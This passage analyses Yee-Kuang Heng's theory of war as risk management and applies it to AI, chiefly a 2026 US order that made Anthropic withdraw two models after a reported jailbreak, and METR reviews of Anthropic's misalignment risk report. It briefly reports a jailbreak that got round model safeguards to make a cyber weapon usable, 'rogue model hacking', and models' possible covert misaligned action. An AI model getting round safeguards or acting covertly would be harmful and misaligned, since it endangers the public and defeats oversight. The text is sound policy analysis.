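Small wars on the edges of empires are harder for Heng's argument to explain. He acknowledged that the United States had fought modest campaigns in Latin America in the early twentieth century, and that other writers saw a resemblance between recent wars and Britain's policing of its colonies. He answered that the American campaigns belonged to a framework of noble goals, and quoted the statesman Elihu Root on obligations "of the highest character". This does not separate the two periods very well, because Clinton and Bush also claimed noble goals, which Heng chose to look past.

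Heng's better defence is that he did not rely on the word "risk" alone. He looked for a set of features that a war can lack. A war that reversed an invasion and ended with the aggressor's surrender would show few of them, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq fell short on about half. The set of features is therefore much narrower than the concept of risk. But the argument needs a rule for how many features a war must have, and Heng's insistence that Iraq did not invalidate his model suggests that he had no such rule in mind.

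### Governing people through risk

Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, criticised the whole project of bringing Beck into security studies. They discussed Rasmussen, Griner and Coker but not Heng, whose book had appeared a year earlier. Their criticism is still relevant to Heng because he shared some of Beck's assumptions.

Beck treated catastrophic risks as real dangers. Aradau and van Munster instead followed Foucault, who studied "governmentality", the ways authorities shape people's conduct. They saw risk as a way of describing a problem so that someone can manage it. They therefore asked what governments do to people when treating terrorism as a risk, whether or not anyone can control it.

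Their account starts with insurance in nineteenth-century France. A worker injured in a factory might have blamed the owner and demanded justice in court or in the streets. Once the state treated accidents as a normal risk of work, the worker could be compensated without anyone having to prove fault or change how the factory ran. Insurance made poverty and injury manageable, but also less political.

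Beck had argued that terrorism breaks this arrangement and leaves governments only pretending to be in control. Aradau and van Munster replied that governments had added precaution to their older methods. Under precaution, officials plan for the worst case, treat the possible damage as irreversible and regard any level of risk as unacceptable. They also shift the burden of proof, so suspects have to show they are harmless.

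This reasoning affects policy far from any battlefield. Britain held terrorist suspects without trial in Belmarsh prison, and Aradau and van Munster argued that the strength of the evidence hardly mattered under such a system, where it could be as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. The official report on the London bombings of July 2005 called the bombers "unexceptional", and if nothing marks out a terrorist in advance, officials have a reason to extend surveillance to everyone. In this account, war is one of many ways to manage risk, alongside detention, border checks and identity cards.

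This criticism applies less to Heng than to Rasmussen, because Heng drew on criminology and on Castel, whom Aradau and van Munster also cite. But he took the techniques from this work and left out most of its concern for the people officials use them on. He later moved closer to his critics when, in 2008, he and Ken McDonagh used the idea of governmentality to study the international campaign against terrorist financing.

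A deeper disagreement is about how much danger governments will tolerate. Heng thought they would settle for reducing it, while Aradau and van Munster thought precaution pushes them towards eliminating it. Their view better explains the invasion of Iraq, but Heng's better explains the years of no-fly zones and the limited spending on Afghan reconstruction. Neither explains well why a government stops tolerating a danger. The attacks of September 2001 are the obvious explanation for Iraq, but they don't provide a theory that applies to other cases.

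Aradau and van Munster also argued that attempts to control the future always fail, and that each failure creates demand for new techniques and more knowledge. This claim may well be true, but it makes their account at least as hard to test as Heng's.

### "What if" reasoning

In 2008 the criminologists Gabe Mythen and Sandra Walklate warned of the dangers of asking "what if?" about terrorism. Applied to war, this reasoning has no natural limit, because someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to justify an attack.

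Blair reasoned this way in a March 2004 speech, which Aradau and van Munster quote. He described the limits of the intelligence on Iraq and asked whether his critics would prefer him "to act, even if it turns out to be wrong", or to do nothing and hope. He also asked how forgiving people would be if he failed to act and the intelligence proved right. This comparison leaves out the harm a mistaken war would do.

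In a case like this, precaution gives a reason against war as well as for it, because war can also do grave and irreversible harm that nobody can rule out beforehand. Coker called this kind of dilemma the "Risk Trap", in which doing too little and doing too much can both be ruinous. A government that applies precaution to only one side of the choice has already decided which danger it cares about more.

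Heng's thesis is not entirely neutral about force, although he could answer that he was describing this reasoning and not recommending it. Beck had hoped that a common fear of terrorism would bring states together. Heng called this "somewhat naive" in the face of al-Qaeda, which he thought governments could only fight. He wrote that such risks required new means of control that included war, which is a recommendation even though it leaves open which wars to fight.

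### After Iraq

Heng's 2006 book already allowed for the possibility that the pattern would not last. One chapter is titled *The Rise and Fall of War as Risk Management?* Heng has also applied risk management to other subjects, for example in a 2016 book on how Singapore handles global risks.

Heng returned to the subject of war in 2018, in a forum on risk in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. The forum's editors called the war-as-risk-management view one of the few serious attempts to work out what living in a risk society means for international security. They also thought the exchange between sociologists and security scholars had been fruitful in the mid-2000s but had led to little since. The forum's contributors still used different definitions of risk, so the question that had divided Heng, Rasmussen and Griner remained open.

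Heng argued in his article that ideas of risk management continued to shape military campaigns. He cited Libya, Syria, the fight against Islamic State, and operations against terrorists in Niger, Yemen and Somalia. He looked at how politicians talked about risk when weighing military action, and identified a continuing reliance on air power and a managerial approach to operations as features of this kind of war.

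The article also considered the shift of attention from terrorism to rivalry between great powers, which is difficult for Heng's framework. A rival great power is closer to what he calls a threat, and if it has nuclear weapons it also brings back the Cold War danger of escalation. *National security risks?* drew a similar conclusion from Russia's interventions in Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and suggested that British strategy might return to the language of threat. Heng's argument may still describe campaigns against weak states and armed groups well, and these can continue during such a rivalry, but it is much less useful for understanding a war between great powers.

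## Does the framework carry over to artificial intelligence?

Heng's framework applies to one part of the AI problem, the fear that others will misuse a powerful model. It fits less well where the danger comes from the technology itself, or where a rival state is building the same technology. Heng has not applied the framework to AI in this way, and his remarks about AI favour ordinary preparation over forceful prevention.

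### What Heng has said about AI

In 2023 Heng gave a talk called "AI and Security as a Boring Apocalypse?". According to the organisers' summary, the University of Tokyo's *AI Trends, Opportunities and Threats*, he asked how far the media were right to portray AI as an existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival. He suggested it may be better to focus on "routine" work, such as fixing systemic vulnerabilities and making social and political institutions more resilient. He also described his projects on AI disinformation and the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

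Heng does treat AI as a risk that governments should prepare for. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge describes his work on national risk assessment and governments' ability to think about the future, "particularly on climate change and AI risks". In 2020 an institute in Singapore that studies public understanding of risk invited him to comment on AI and Japan's response to COVID-19, according to the University of Tokyo's *Professor Yee-Kuang Heng was invited by the Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute* (2020).

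The 2023 talk differs in emphasis from the thesis, which preferred anticipation (trying to stop a harm before it happens) to resilience (helping a society absorb it). In a more recent interview, the University of Tokyo's *International Security, Joint Military Exercises, and Scenario Planning*, Heng combined the two. He said the central question of national security is how well a country can limit the damage from a worst case and how quickly it can respond. He recommended planning for several plausible futures, because past data are a poor guide to abrupt changes. He didn't discuss AI, but this advice suits it quite well, since there is no long record of AI disasters to extrapolate from.

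### Boring apocalypses

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) objected that existential risk researchers looked mostly for single events that could kill everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. They argued that slower combinations of lesser failures could also kill everyone, and might be more likely to.

They wrote the idea as a product, borrowed from the study of natural disasters:

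existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The formula treats risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent of contact between the two. Halving a society's vulnerability would therefore reduce the risk as much as halving the hazard. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly as a reminder that risk can be reduced in more than one way.

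Liu and colleagues used AI as one of their examples. Automated surveillance might help governments find someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime target its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear weapons that deter attack only while hidden. Heng would call these boomerang effects. Liu and colleagues also worried that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda could make people so distrustful that states could no longer cooperate against other dangers.

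Heng's borrowing from Castel also applies to AI most directly in this kind of surveillance. The French alert system for infants still relied on doctors and home visits. Software that combines location data with records of people's communications could score a whole population cheaply. The human check would then be the slow and expensive step, and in a war, officials would have a strong incentive to shorten it.

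Reducing vulnerability in this way is close to what Heng calls reshaping the environment. In the wars Heng studies, states used force abroad to act on the hazard, whereas his advice on AI is mostly about weaknesses at home. This advice keeps the modest aims of risk management but does not involve violence.

Routine work may not be enough. Liu and colleagues themselves thought that research on keeping advanced AI aligned with human values was necessary, and objected only to treating it as the whole problem. By August 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was citing "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". Better computer security, which is routine in Heng's sense, would help against these. But some of the danger depends on how companies train and control their models, which resilient institutions elsewhere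 can't do for them.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A recent case shows how Heng's three stages might apply to AI, though he does not apply them this way himself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, after Commerce lifted the controls.

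Officials described the danger behind the order in several ways. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon usable. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but did not explain how the models would help with such intelligence work. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

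This is the language of risk, but no official published an estimate of how likely an attack was. Officials seem to have judged the danger mainly by what the model could do. Heng defines a threat by both capability and intention, but intention hardly appears here, because the order did not identify anyone who was planning an attack. It restricted people by nationality, which served much like one of Castel's risk factors. Officials also judged Anthropic's conduct, and one blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Heng's definition of risk is loose enough to cover all these judgements, since the harm was grave and its probability unknown.

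A stricter analysis would have estimated how much the withdrawal reduced the chance of an attack, since the benefit of withdrawing a model is roughly that reduction multiplied by the harm an attack would cause. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, the withdrawal barely reduced the chance of an attack, and even a terrible harm would not justify the order. The government's best reply would be that a jailbreak that found small flaws in one test might find worse ones if other people used it. That is possible, but this kind of "what if" reasoning has no natural limit.

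Commerce's conduct fits Heng's scheme well. It acted in anticipation, and Rozenshtein observed that it could justify such a broad ban only on "prophylactic grounds". The order shifted the burden of proof by requiring a licence for something Anthropic had been free to do. Commerce issued it without public consultation or a review by other departments. The order aimed to remove an opportunity for harm rather than catch anyone who meant to cause it.

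The government was already setting up surveillance. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to give it access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order also told security agencies to build a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Intervention then began to look routine. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider release.

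Another explanation is that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company in court since early in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which is odd if ability was the reason for acting. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weakens this objection, because it shows that officials also worried about another company's model. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, a difference that risk alone does not explain. Heng's method sets hidden motives aside, so it would leave out much of this dispute.

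The Commerce Department never said what would count as success. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged it to state what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say how large those risks had been in June.

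If success meant that nobody used the models for a major cyberattack, 19 days without such an attack are almost no evidence of success. Engineers could run a better test by trying the same jailbreak before and after a repair to see whether it still worked. This would not prove that the danger of an attack had fallen, but NATO had no comparable test after Kosovo, because it could not rerun the war without the bombing.

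### A danger made at home

AI is a manufactured risk, the kind Heng set aside when he adapted Beck, but how much this matters depends on the danger. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, separates deliberate misuse of AI from malfunctions and from the effects of widespread use, such as mass job losses. Heng's framework suits misuse, where the danger still comes from other people and a government can try to limit their opportunities. It is much less useful for malfunctions or mass job losses, because there is no hostile group to watch or contain.

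Beck's original theory is more useful here because it treats governments and industry as sources of danger. The government that withdrew Fable had also encouraged companies to build such models quickly. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a rule placing export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Amazon, which reportedly found the jailbreak, was also a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Heng's three stages begin once a government has noticed a danger, so they leave out the earlier decisions that produced it.

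AI differs from Beck's example of CFCs, whose harm came as a surprise, because AI companies publish long assessments of the damage their products might do. Ignorance therefore explains less than it did for Beck. Companies and governments go on producing a danger they can already describe in large part because of commercial and national rivalry.

Applying the framework to AI also means bringing back Beck's point that defining a risk is a form of power. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* called the June order part of the "securitisation" of advanced AI, in which decisions about access move from ordinary politics to security officials. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published its framework for new models, so outsiders did not know which ones it covered. Heng could study what governments did after deciding what the risks were,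 because leaders argued for their wars in public. This is much harder when the definition of the risk is secret.

### Where control is possible

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic is an American company and keeps its models on its own servers, so foreign users never had the models themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology, and a company can cut off access at any time.

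This doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints. It also doesn't work against foreign competitors. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop advanced models, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could hand them a victory.

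Heng's feasibility condition, which Iraq met in 2003 and North Korea did not, is awkward when applied to AI, because a government can most easily restrain the companies under its own laws, whether or not they are the most dangerous. Using force against a nuclear-armed rival's computing centres would risk nuclear escalation. Agreed limits would probably do more than either rival could do alone, but Heng's framework offers little guidance on how adversaries might agree on them.

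The June action was also not a war. Most of the parts of Heng's framework that fit it came from criminology and environmental policy, where they described peaceful regulation before he applied them to bombing. The good fit is therefore weak support for his claim about war in particular.

### Why has there been no catastrophe?

Judging success by non-events is also a problem with AI. Companies have released many powerful models without a catastrophe, either because their safeguards work or because the models could not have caused one anyway.

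Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to separate these explanations. Its part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. This argument mixes Heng's two categories because it starts from what a model can do and how it tends to behave, which is close to capability and intention, and ends with the likelihood of a catastrophe.

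The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, giving much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

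Because capabilities are growing, it matters why a risk is low. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model can cause a catastrophe. The risk then cannot exceed 1 per cent, even if every safeguard fails. If the chance for a later model is 50 per cent, keeping the risk low depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and the absence of a catastrophe with the earlier model is very little evidence that they work. The missing weapons in Iraq raised a similar problem.

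AI developers can at least look for warning signs before a disaster. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With such a threshold, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed it, not only whether a catastrophe has happened. But the threshold reduces the danger only if the company or a government has decided in advance what to do when a model crosses it.
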